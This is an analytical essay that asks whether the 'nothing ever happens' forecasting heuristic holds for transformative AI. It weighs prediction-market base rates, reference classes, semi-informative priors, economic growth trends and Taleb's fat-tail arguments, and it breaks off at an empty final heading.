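# Does "Nothing Ever Happens" Fail for Transformative AI? Base Rates, Fat Tails and Trend Forecasts

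## What is "nothing ever happens", and does its base rate apply to AI?

"Nothing ever happens" is a forecasting rule of thumb that predicted dramatic events usually don't occur, so one should bet on the status quo. The phrase is an internet meme that hardly anyone means literally. It is popular with traders on prediction markets, where a contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Blockworks' *Why investors should say 'no' more often* explains the phrase as the idea that markets, and life, often stay stable despite constant dramatic headlines.

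People now apply the rule to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, with change at least on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. People often confuse three claims about such AI: that radical change is likely, that nobody can rule it out, and that being wrong about it would have very serious consequences whatever the odds. Assuming no change by default directly answers the first claim, but it is a much weaker answer to the second and barely addresses the third.

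The rule rests on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. A forecaster can use the base rate as a prior, the probability they give a claim before looking at the evidence specific to it, and then adjust. Most of the argument over AI is about which past cases belong in the reference class.

### Why the rule works in politics

The rule suits political questions because of how people write them. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) gives the example of whether Pakistan will carry out a military strike on India by Friday. Because the question names one event and a short deadline, No wins if the status quo lasts just a few more days.

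How often "No" turns out to be the right answer depends heavily on the deadline. If an event has a steady 20 percent chance of happening in any given year, its chance in a particular week is about 0.4 percent, so a forecaster who answers "No" every week will be right more than 99 times in 100. Over ten years, the same event has an 89 percent chance of happening at least once. A good record on weekly questions is therefore poor evidence about the next decade, and forecasts of transformative AI usually cover decades.

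The statistic most often cited for the rule comes from Polymarket, a large prediction market. According to Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket*, the platform's accuracy page listed 73.3 percent of all resolved markets as No. The share is that high partly because Polymarket can split a single event into several Yes/No markets. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, count 4.13 markets per political event on average, though the median is one. If Polymarket lists an election with four candidates as four markets, three of them have to resolve No, even if the election brings down the government. Politics also made up only 4.1 percent of the resolved markets in their sample, while sports, where a No may just mean that a team lost, made up 52.4 percent.

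In April 2026 the artist and former Apple researcher Sterling Crispin released Nothing Ever Happens, a trading bot based on the statistic. It buys only No contracts. Protos reported that the bot was losing money but did not say how much, and Crispin had warned his followers not to expect profits.

Buying No is profitable on average only if the price is low enough. If 73.3 percent of contracts resolve No, a No contract is worth 73.3 cents on average, so a buyer loses an average of 6.7 cents when paying 80 cents and 1.7 cents when paying 75. Crispin acknowledged this problem, set a ceiling of 65 cents and had the bot look for new markets priced nearer 50, which on paper leaves a comfortable margin. But 73.3 percent is an average over every market on the platform, which is a different reference class from the markets where No costs about 50 cents. In those markets, traders see some reason to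 expect the event. If their prices are about right, the markets resolve No about half the time and the margin disappears.

Studies that compare outcomes with prices give the rule better support than the raw split does. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, a US exchange. In markets about a single named person or company, they found, Yes contracts cost too much at every level of probability. Traders buy Yes in those markets about 61 percent of the time and Yes wins about 32 percent of the time, as Edelstein (2026) reports in a summary of the paper. The market makers on the other side earned 1.91 cents per contract. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that political contracts bought below 10 cents lost 16 percent on average when every market counts equally, while those bought at 90 cents or more gained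 about 1 percent. (Their cheap contracts include unlikely Nos as well as unlikely Yeses. Across all categories, moreover, the loss on cheap contracts turns into a 4.1 percent gain when the authors group related markets by event.)

So crowds do overpay for bets on dramatic events in at least some kinds of market, and betting against them has earned a little money. This supports a useful but small correction to crowd forecasts, and doesn't justify cutting a 50 percent forecast to 5 percent.

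### The rock and the volcano

The writer Scott Alexander has argued that the rule could be worthless even if it is right nearly all the time. In an essay that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong* (2022) quotes at length and answers, Alexander describes experts whose advice never varies, including a security guard who blames every noise on the wind and a futurist who dismisses every new technology. Each is right 99.9 percent of the time, but Alexander objects that a rock with the same message carved on it would do the job equally well.

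One of his examples is a queen who rules a volcanic island. The volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, regardless of the year before, and the warning signs are faint. Some of her volcanologists study the signs and occasionally raise an alarm. Others have stopped looking and always report confidently that all is well. Because the alarms keep proving false, the queen punishes the people who raise them and promotes the others. When the volcano erupts after five hundred years, the only volcanologists left are those who always say that all is well.

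The story is fairly plausible, because at those odds the chance of five quiet centuries is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 percent. People who never look will therefore more likely than not keep a perfect record. Alexander also worries that someone who starts out 99.9 percent confident may move to 99.999 percent after hearing several experts agree, even though the experts were only applying the same rule.

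Keeping score helps less than one might expect. The usual measure for a binary forecast (a probability that a defined event will or will not happen, whatever its size) is the Brier score. Take the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Now take a thousand years with one eruption. A forecaster who always says 0 is exactly right 999 times and off by 1 once, for a score of 0.001. A forecaster who always gives the true probability, 0.001, scores

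(999 × 0.001² + 0.999²) / 1000 = 0.000999.

The gap between them is one millionth, and in any stretch without an eruption the forecaster who says 0 scores better. Even real skill barely improves the score. Suppose a volcanologist can narrow the danger to ten of the thousand years, gives 10 percent in each of those and 0 in the rest, and the eruption comes in one of the ten. The volcanologist's Brier score would be 0.0009, even though the queen could save everyone by evacuating the island for those ten years.

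Mowshowitz doubts that the rock would do so well in a real contest. He argues that a forecaster who gives every possible change a probability near zero takes a ruinous loss the first time one happens. That depends on the scoring rule. Under a logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is infinite when an event forecast at 0 occurs. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a single miss is at most 1, which has little effect on the average over a thousand questions.

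His other objection seems stronger. Outside toy examples, it is often unclear which answer counts as "no change". For example, a forecaster might be asked whether any country of at least five million people will fall into dictatorship in the next ten years. Several countries have done so recently, so it would be unusual if none did. Mowshowitz still recommends the rule as a reminder, even to the best superforecasters, who have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. He also points out that false alarms do harm, such as keeping ships in port for hurricanes that never come. A forecasting record alone is not enough to weigh that harm against the harm of missing a rare disaster.

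The scoring is too weak to show which volcanologists never look, or whether the ones who raise alarms know anything.

### Which past cases count

The queen's wise men had worked out the odds of an eruption, but with AI, people disagree about which past events to count. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander compares two reference classes. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them wiped out humanity, which suggests an extinction rate of about 0 percent. But by his count, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human ancestor about a dozen times and wiped it out every time, which suggests a rate of about 100 percent. Users of the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

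Both of his classes concern extinction, which is a much narrower outcome than transformation. Steam power changed how most people live but did not threaten the species. We therefore can't infer the rate of transformation from a zero rate of extinction.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to put numbers on the dispute. His reason for starting from reference classes is the record of the method elsewhere: Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting found that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and adjust. He gathered several classes that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to and estimated how often the outcome of interest occurred in each. His main estimates for a fifty-year span look like this:

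| Reference class | Outcome counted | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Another species dies out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Humanity dies out | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | A serious defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | An AI system kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Humanity dies out | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
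| Major inventions | The invention transforms society | 1.3 to 17.8% | 13.7% |

Different ways of combining the classes give priors for AI-caused human extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03 and 4 percent. The priors for AI control over the resources humans now hold range from 5 to 60 percent. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and says it involves many judgment calls.

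The ends of the extinction range differ by a factor of more than 1,600, so anyone who says "the base rate" is low has already chosen a reference class. Still, most of the classes do not support better-than-even odds of catastrophe, nor do they make the probability so small that concern about AI rests only on the size of the loss. For transformation, the last row of the table is the most relevant, and its 13.7 percent is well above zero. That figure depends on a subjective list of which inventions were major and which of those transformed society, and "transformed" there may well mean something less than another Industrial Revolution.

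Even within a single class, the same extinctions can give very different base rates, depending on the judgment call of which species to average over. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, went extinct shortly after humans arrived, so the rate is about 50 percent if humans are the reference class. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other great apes caused, so averaging over all eight great ape species gives 6.25 percent, and averaging over some 450 primate species gives about 0.1 percent.

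The estimate from past inventions has a different weakness. It depends heavily on the starting assumption, because no invention has killed humanity and nobody would be around to record it if one had. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. After n inventions that haven't killed humanity, this gives the next one a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of doing so, which is 4.5 percent after ten inventions and 0.5 percent after a hundred. People will disagree about how many past inventions looked threatening enough to count.

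He doesn't think this makes the method useless. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the exercise at least shows which one a forecast depends on. A high estimate of the danger relies on comparisons with what humans did to other animals, and a very low one relies on comparisons with asteroids and supernovae.

### The appeal to radical uncertainty

Another response to such a wide spread is to give up on numbers. The economist Tyler Cowen did roughly this in a 2023 post that *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes at length. He argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He considered extinction a distant possibility, like every other specific future, and advised going ahead with AI. He added that destruction is easier to describe than a world that adapts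 and carries on, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

Cowen expects AI to overturn most existing arrangements. He applies the default that nothing will happen only to predictions of catastrophe.

Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the inference that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He asks the reader to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. There is no base rate for that, and few people would find the lack of one reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1 percent chance would not help either, because anyone can make the list longer by splitting the harmless outcomes more finely. When he wrote this, he put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33 percent.

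Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't favor the safe outcome. But he also says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50 percent, and his own objection applies to that claim. "The aliens will kill us", "the aliens will trade with us" and "the aliens will ignore us" can't all have a probability of one half. We can't get a probability from ignorance without first choosing how to divide up the possibilities, which is the reference-class problem again. He also doesn't answer Cowen's remark about pessimism, which is a decent reason to discount vivid stories of doom, though not to zero.

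### Calling a case unprecedented

In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* (2026), Jacob Zucker agrees that most predicted catastrophes don't arrive and that continuity is a reasonable default for most questions on most days. But he argues that the rule is less reliable when a case falls outside the sample it came from. His main example is Covid. On January 31, 2020, the news site Vox told readers on Twitter that the new virus would not become a deadly pandemic. A week later one of its own reporters, Kelsey Piper, wrote that too much was unknown to offer that assurance. She did better than the tweet because she didn't treat an unknown risk as zero, but she didn't predict what followed either. The bad outcome in her article was a death toll in the tens of thousands.

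However, Covid is an awkward example of a case without precedent, because the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 gave a usable base rate. The people offering reassurance ignored it, which looks more like choosing a poor reference class than lacking one. The German case counts in Asterisk show a default failing more clearly. A week before the Omicron variant hit, a Kalshi market put the chance of more than 35,000 cases in the last full week of December 2021 at 3 percent, and it resolved Yes.

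Zucker is equally critical of people who say "we just don't know" and stop there. He wants forecasters to commit to a view and revise it, and for AI he turns to Metaculus, a forecasting site that doesn't use real money. Its forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that by 2050 AI will have fizzled, ending up about as important as nuclear power. They gave the other 90 percent to outcomes, good and bad, at least on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Zucker concedes that the 269 forecasters may belong to a community with a distorted view of AI.

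Some people who follow AI closely hold the intermediate view that nothing ever happens until superintelligence does. They point out that anyone shown today's coding agents in 2021 would have expected far more upheaval by now than has occurred. They infer that daily life will look normal until very late, and then change abruptly. Critics answer that AI companies' revenue, at about 0.4 percent of US output, is already substantial and growing fast. They also dispute whether the rule means that the world stays as it is or that existing trends continue. Both readings give the same forecast for a question with a deadline this Friday, but they give different forecasts for AI, because a steep trend that continues leads to a very different world.

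Alexander still relies on the rule to some extent, despite his rock argument. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gives a 25 percent chance that AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. His reasons for leaving the remaining quarter to later dates or never include "a naive overapplication of the Nothing Ever Happens heuristic", the chance that he is wrong about everything, and the fact that some smart people regard AI as a normal technology. He doesn't say how much of the quarter each reason accounts for.

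The skeptic's best point is that anyone can escape any base rate by calling a case unprecedented. Every case is unprecedented in some respect, and the people who predicted earlier upheavals that never came had their reasons too. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration, and by 1909 was predicting that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over transformative AI depends mostly on beliefs about history and technological change and much less on the technology, and that those who call transformation inevitable carry a heavy burden of argument.

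That burden is real, but skeptics share it, because putting AI in the class of overhyped inventions is also a choice that needs a defense. A fair test for either side is to name the feature that supposedly sets the case apart and check whether past cases with that feature turned out differently. A virus being new fails this test, since most new viruses have little effect, while its spreading easily between people who have no immunity passes. The features proposed for AI include the growth of the world economy since about 1800 and the short history of AI research, and both have records that can be checked.

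## Is our era too unusual for ordinary base rates?

Some people think the usual base rates don't apply to AI because our whole era is too unusual. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, made a detailed case for this in *Forecasting transformative AI* in 2021. He gave transformative AI a better than 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

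### The most important century

In his series *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky makes the larger claim that this century could settle humanity's long-term future, for better or worse. If transformative AI arrives, he sees at least a 50 percent chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least a 50 percent chance that whatever takes over can build a stable civilization across the galaxy, lasting billions of years. Multiplying his two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century by the first 50 percent gives 33 percent, and multiplying that by the second gives 17 percent. These figures roughly match the 15 to 30 percent chance he gives that ours is the most important century in one sense or the other.

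The obvious objection is that only one century can be the most important. Depending on who counts as human, people have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and a random century has a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

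Karnofsky replies that our century is not a random pick, because if billions of years lie ahead, we live very near the start, when the future is more likely to still be open. Technology has been compounding for only about 10,000 years, and people already have computers and space probes. He therefore thinks it reasonable to expect the launch of a stable galaxy-wide civilization in the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10 percent chance in the next 100. If the probability is spread evenly, either assumption gives each of those centuries a 1 in 1,000 chance.

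Much of the gain comes from asking when one particular event will happen instead of which century matters most. Anyone who doubts that humans will ever settle the galaxy can reject the reply at that step.

Even from 1 in 1,000, it is a long way to 15 percent. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A 1 in 1,000 chance is odds of 1 to 999, and 15 percent is odds of 15 to 85, so the evidence has to supply a factor of

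(15/85) ÷ (1/999) ≈ 176.

Reaching 30 percent takes a factor of about 428. Karnofsky puts the gap at a factor of roughly 100 and accepts that he still has a burden of proof. In support, he points out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined, that science may have advanced more in the last five centuries than in all earlier ones, and that programmable computers are less than a century old. These facts count as evidence, but they overlap too much for us to multiply their weights as if they were independent.

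### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that this is probably false. He measures a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing them for later. He tests the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. In an earlier essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he wrote that he had the impression that many people he knew who cared most about the far future would give a similar claim a probability above 30 percent.

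MacAskill's prior treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 10 million to raise that chance to 1 in 10. A randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance multiplies the odds by about 3, and MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology deserve much more weight than that.

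He also finds the claim "fishy". Someone who concludes that they live at the turning point of history should suspect their own reasoning, just as they should suspect a bad shuffle if they dealt a whole deck in perfect order. People easily overrate the importance of what is happening around them. MacAskill's example is Li Si, a Qin dynasty philosopher who told his ruler that theirs was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

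Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes a huge future population. Parfit called our time a hinge partly because humanity might not survive it, so the size of that population is uncertain, and this uncertainty raises the prior. Suppose a raffle has sold either 10 tickets or a million, with equal probability. Your ticket has about a 5 percent chance of winning, even though the average number of tickets is about 500,000, because there may be only 10. Similarly, if there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, the prior for being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000. The 10 percent is open to dispute, but even a 0.1 percent chance gives a prior of about 1 in 8 million, well above MacAskill's 1 in 100 million.

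MacAskill's second argument is inductive. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches, knew nothing of most threats to humanity and would have done better to pass any spare resources on to us. Knowledge is still growing, so later people should be more influential than we are. Mogensen answers that this argument depends on the present being more influential than all earlier times, a kind of claim that the random-draw prior makes improbable. He also finds the distinction between spending and investing too unclear to support the comparison.

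MacAskill grants that fast economic growth makes our time unusual. He says that someone who gives even a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10 percent chance that we live among the most influential 10,000 years. Dividing 10 percent evenly among a hundred centuries gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same prior Karnofsky reached. MacAskill still questions why the most influential century should be this one and not one of the next few dozen.

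The hinge argument counts mainly against the stronger view, which MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the first superintelligence will decide the entire future. It matters less for transformative AI in general, because a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution doesn't have to be the most important event ever.

### How long people have been trying

Earlier transformations give a more direct base rate. If we count two, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in roughly a hundred centuries, the rate is about 2 percent per century. But this gives a medieval century the same weight as the twentieth. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, also assumes two past transformations, but makes the chance in each year proportional to how much technology advanced that year. This gives a modern rate of about 1 in 130 per year, or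 roughly 50 percent over a century if it stays constant. Davidson uses the figure only as a ceiling because two cases are very few, but it shows how much the base rate depends on whether we count centuries or progress.

His report for Open Philanthropy is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI. He uses the term "semi-informative prior" for what that person should believe about AGI, because the person knows almost nothing else about AI.

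The starting point is the rule of succession, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of that chance are equally likely at first. After n failures in a row, the next trial then fails with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If each year is a trial, there were 65 failures by 2021 and 15 trials to come by 2036. The chance that all 15 fail is

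66/67 × 67/68 × … × 80/81 = 66/81 = 81.5%,

which leaves an 18.5 percent chance of AGI.

Davidson considers this far too high. The rule implies a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years, but ambitious projects rarely succeed that fast. He instead lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance. If that is 1 in N, the chance for the next year after n years without success is 1/(N + n). Starting from 1 in 300, the chance for the next year after 65 years without success is 1 in 365, and the chance of success within the next 15 years is 15/379, or about 4 percent.

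A value of 1 in 300 implies a 25 percent chance of AGI within a century of work. Davidson bases this partly on other ambitious goals of serious research fields. He lists 11 that were achieved, in a median time of 75 years, and lowers his estimate because the list leaves out failures. He regards anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as reasonable, which gives a 1.5 to 9 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

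The 65 years of failure lower the estimate by less than one percentage point. Without them, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 would give 4.8 percent over 15 years. A forecaster who wants a much lower number must have thought from the start that AGI would take many centuries. That is a possible view, but the failure to build AGI since the 1950s is weak evidence for it.

Davidson's published estimates are 8 percent by 2036 (with a range of 1 to 18 percent), 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100. They are higher than 4 percent because he measures effort by growth in research and computing power as well as by calendar years. Research in the United States as a whole grew by about 4.3 percent a year, while AI research grew by about 11 percent, so one year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 65 past years become about 162 and the next 15 become about 37, which raises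 the chance by 2036 to between 7 and 8 percent. (Davidson's own figure, with slightly different dates, is 8.) Using growth in the computing power for the largest AI systems instead gives 15 percent, because it has been even faster. The computing-power calculations draw partly on Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 method of forecasting from the computation used by brains and evolution. Davidson gives each of the three measures an initial weight of 30 percent and reserves the last 10 percent for AGI being impossible.

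A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer on LessWrong, calls the method useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" at AGI is. Davidson answers that the trials are a convenience and that other models with similar inputs give similar results. The inputs are a bigger weakness, since he chose many of them by intuition. The method also ignores how capable AI has become. Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high because the best systems of 2021 were far from AGI, but that objection is weaker now.

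Karnofsky describes Davidson's estimates as not much lower than his own. That is true for 2036, but for 2100 Karnofsky gives about 67 percent and Davidson gives 20. Moving from 20 percent to 67 requires evidence that is about eight times as likely if AGI is coming this century as if it isn't. The two forecasts differ slightly in subject, since AI could transform the world without being fully general. A factor of eight is substantial, but it is far smaller than the factor of 176 for the most important century.

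### Economic growth over 200 years and over 10,000

Skeptics can also object that the world economy doesn't change as fast as such forecasts require. It has grown by a few percent a year for about 200 years. Davidson's second report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), considers whether growth could exceed 30 percent a year before 2100. He notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily, at about 2 percent a year, for 150 years. In a survey he cites, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year to 2100. However, the organizers showed them growth data only for the twentieth century and did not ask about extreme outcomes.

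Over 10,000 years, by contrast, growth has accelerated. World growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits an equation, which allows for random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. When extrapolated, the equation projects infinite output around 2047, give or take 16 years. Infinite output is impossible, so Karnofsky takes the result to mean explosive growth by 2043–2065.

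Roodman himself puts little trust in the date. When he fitted the equation only to data up to 1700, it underpredicted output in 1820, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the earlier record suggests. Under the equation, the chance that growth never explodes is also just 1 in 10⁶⁹, a figure that leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated world population in a similar way and, apparently as a joke, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth instead peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

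Davidson offers an explanation that fits both records. For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. From about 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. This broke the loop, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI that could replace workers and researchers would restore the loop, because more output would pay for more AI.

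This is a good answer to the claim that growth can't speed up, but the speedup depends on first having the AI, so the history of growth isn't separate evidence that such AI is coming. Davidson's conclusions are correspondingly modest. In Open Philanthropy's summary, he gives a probability of at least 10 percent to AI driving explosive growth this century, and at least 25 percent to growth slowing so much that by 2100 the economy doubles only every 50 years or so.

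Steady growth is also evidence against imminent transformation, since an economy on the verge of it should probably be speeding up already. Karnofsky concedes this and says the lack of acceleration makes him especially skeptical of forecasts that put transformative AI in 2036 or earlier.

Karnofsky argues separately, in *This Can't Go On*, that steady growth must end. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Growth must therefore fade, accelerate until it reaches a limit, or end in collapse.

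Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* tries to answer readers who objected that creativity can keep improving life without using more material. Even if he is right, the limit is 82 centuries away. At 2 percent a year, the economy of 2100 would be less than five times the size of the economy of 2021. Growth could also fade gradually over thousands of years, as someone who believes nothing ever happens would bet. Other readers told Karnofsky to call them in a few thousand years. His *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* explains that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would, and to that observer the present rate of growth has only just begun. This is a fair way to see how unusual the period is, but it gives no reason to expect the change by 2100.

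The argument gives more support to the claim about the most important century. If growth this fast can last only another 80 centuries or so, ours is one of the roughly 80 fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. Someone sure that the most important century is among them would start from a probability of 1 in 80, and would need evidence that multiplies the odds by only 14 to reach 15 percent.

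### The record of AI hype

Karnofsky also responds to the objection that enthusiasts have always said transformative AI was imminent. He relies on an Open Philanthropy review of past forecasts, which found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early failures had made them cautious. The boom of the early 1980s seems to have been mostly about expert systems, which are programs for narrow commercial tasks. Karnofsky concludes that there was one period of inflated expectations about human-level AI, and that it doesn't justify placing a massive burden of proof on careful estimates today.

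He is probably right that the usual story of endless false alarms is wrong. But that one period makes up most of the record, and the field's own experts were among those who misjudged it. Their mistake is a reason to discount confidence among AI researchers. It shouldn't lower Davidson's 8 percent, which didn't rely on their opinions and already accounts for the failure to build AGI.

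## Do fat tails and the risk of ruin defeat a bet on the status quo?

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, objects that the likelihood of an event is often the wrong thing to estimate, because someone who is right nearly every time can still lose everything on one miss. If so, "nothing ever happens" could be a dangerous rule even if it is usually correct.

### Thin tails and fat tails

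Human weight has thin tails. Nobody weighs more than ten average adults, so adding one person barely changes the total weight of a large crowd. Wealth has fat tails, meaning that rare extremes account for much of the total. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that a single person can be richer than the poorest two billion.

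Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives a more exact test, which takes the average size of everything above a threshold K and divides it by K. As K grows, this ratio falls to 1 if the tails are thin and stays above 1 if they are fat.

In *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, Taleb explains fat tails by comparing people with companies. A person who reaches 100 can expect about two more years. Companies with more than $10 million in sales average about $15 million, and those with more than $2 billion average about $3 billion. If human lifetimes worked that way, a centenarian could expect another 50 years and a thousand-year-old another 500. Large companies have no typical size, and Taleb thinks the same is true of wars and pandemics. A forecast that "there will be a war" covers both a clash that kills two people and a war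 that kills 600,000.

### The chance of an event and the size of the loss

Taleb's favorite illustration is a trader who tells his boss that the market will probably go up but has bet on it going down. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance of a 1 percent rise and a 30 percent chance of a 10 percent fall. The market will probably rise, but the expected change is a fall of 2.3 percent, so the trader's bet is consistent with his forecast.

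Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put this into a formula. Let P_K be the probability that a loss exceeds K, and let G_K be the expected loss, counting only the cases beyond K. Then

G_K = K·P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term would be enough on its own if every loss beyond the threshold were exactly K. The second term adds the amount by which losses exceed K. A binary forecast estimates only P_K.

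Many fat-tailed quantities follow a Pareto distribution at large sizes, which means that P_x shrinks in proportion to x^(−α). The number α is the tail index, and a lower α means a fatter tail. The integral then equals K·P_K/(α − 1), and the total is

G_K = K·P_K·α/(α − 1).

At α = 3, the expected loss is 1.5 times what someone would get by multiplying the probability by the threshold. At α = 1.1 it is 11 times as much, and at α = 1 or below it is infinite. Taleb and his co-authors put α well below 1 for both wars and pandemics. (Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite, but it depends almost entirely on the few worst cases.)

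A small error in a growth rate can also cause a large error in a forecast. If cases of a disease grow by 10 percent a day, they multiply about 300-fold in 60 days, but at 12 percent a day they multiply about 900-fold. Forecasts of AI's effects would have the same problem if those effects compound, which might happen if AI speeds up AI research.

This is a good reason not to judge the rule by its record on prediction markets. Someone who buys a No contract can lose only its price, but a government that ignores a coming pandemic has no such limit on its losses. Still, nobody can apply the formula to transformative AI, because estimating α requires a set of past cases and there isn't one.

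### Fat tails don't make the event likely

Fat tails make a wrong "no" more harmful, but they don't show that transformative AI is likely. They can even make "no" the right answer more often. With a bell curve, about 68 percent of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the average. With a common fat-tailed alternative (Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation), about 82 percent do. Someone who always bets against a move of more than one standard deviation would therefore win more often in the fat-tailed world. But moves of more than five standard deviations would be over 5,000 times as common as under the bell curve. According to Taleb, option traders know that fatter tails can make fixed-payout bets less valuable, and happily sell them to newcomers who expect the opposite.

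A forecaster who gives transformative AI a 10 percent chance this century can accept Taleb's whole argument about fat tails and still say that such AI probably won't arrive in that time. But the argument does undermine the further conclusion that there is no need to prepare, which is the mistake the queen's volcanologists encouraged.

Taleb also argues that a long quiet period doesn't rule out fat tails, because such periods are normal for fat-tailed processes. A single huge event, however, can refute an assumption of thin tails. He would therefore assume fat tails unless something known about the process rules out extremes, as biology rules out a person five kilometers tall. In his work on wars, the average wait for one that kills more than 10 million people is a bit over 100 years. If such wars arrive at random with an average wait of 100 years, the chance of 80 years without one is about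 45 percent, so the calm since 1945 is weak evidence that war is dying out.

This is right about wars, but a theory that fits both calm and disaster gets little support from either. A quiet period is still evidence against frequent disasters. If disasters came every 20 years on average, the chance of 80 quiet years would be only about 2 percent. Similarly, in Davidson's calculation, decades without AGI count heavily only against the view that it was easy to build.

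Unpredictability doesn't settle the odds against transformative AI either. In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb observed that a Stone Age planner who could predict the wheel would already be on the way to building one. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues similarly that forecasts of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 are baseless, because nobody can specify what operations a machine would need to carry out to build it. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) replies that this argument proves too much. This seems correct, since people have often foreseen a technology before they knew how to build it.

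### Repeated risks and ruin

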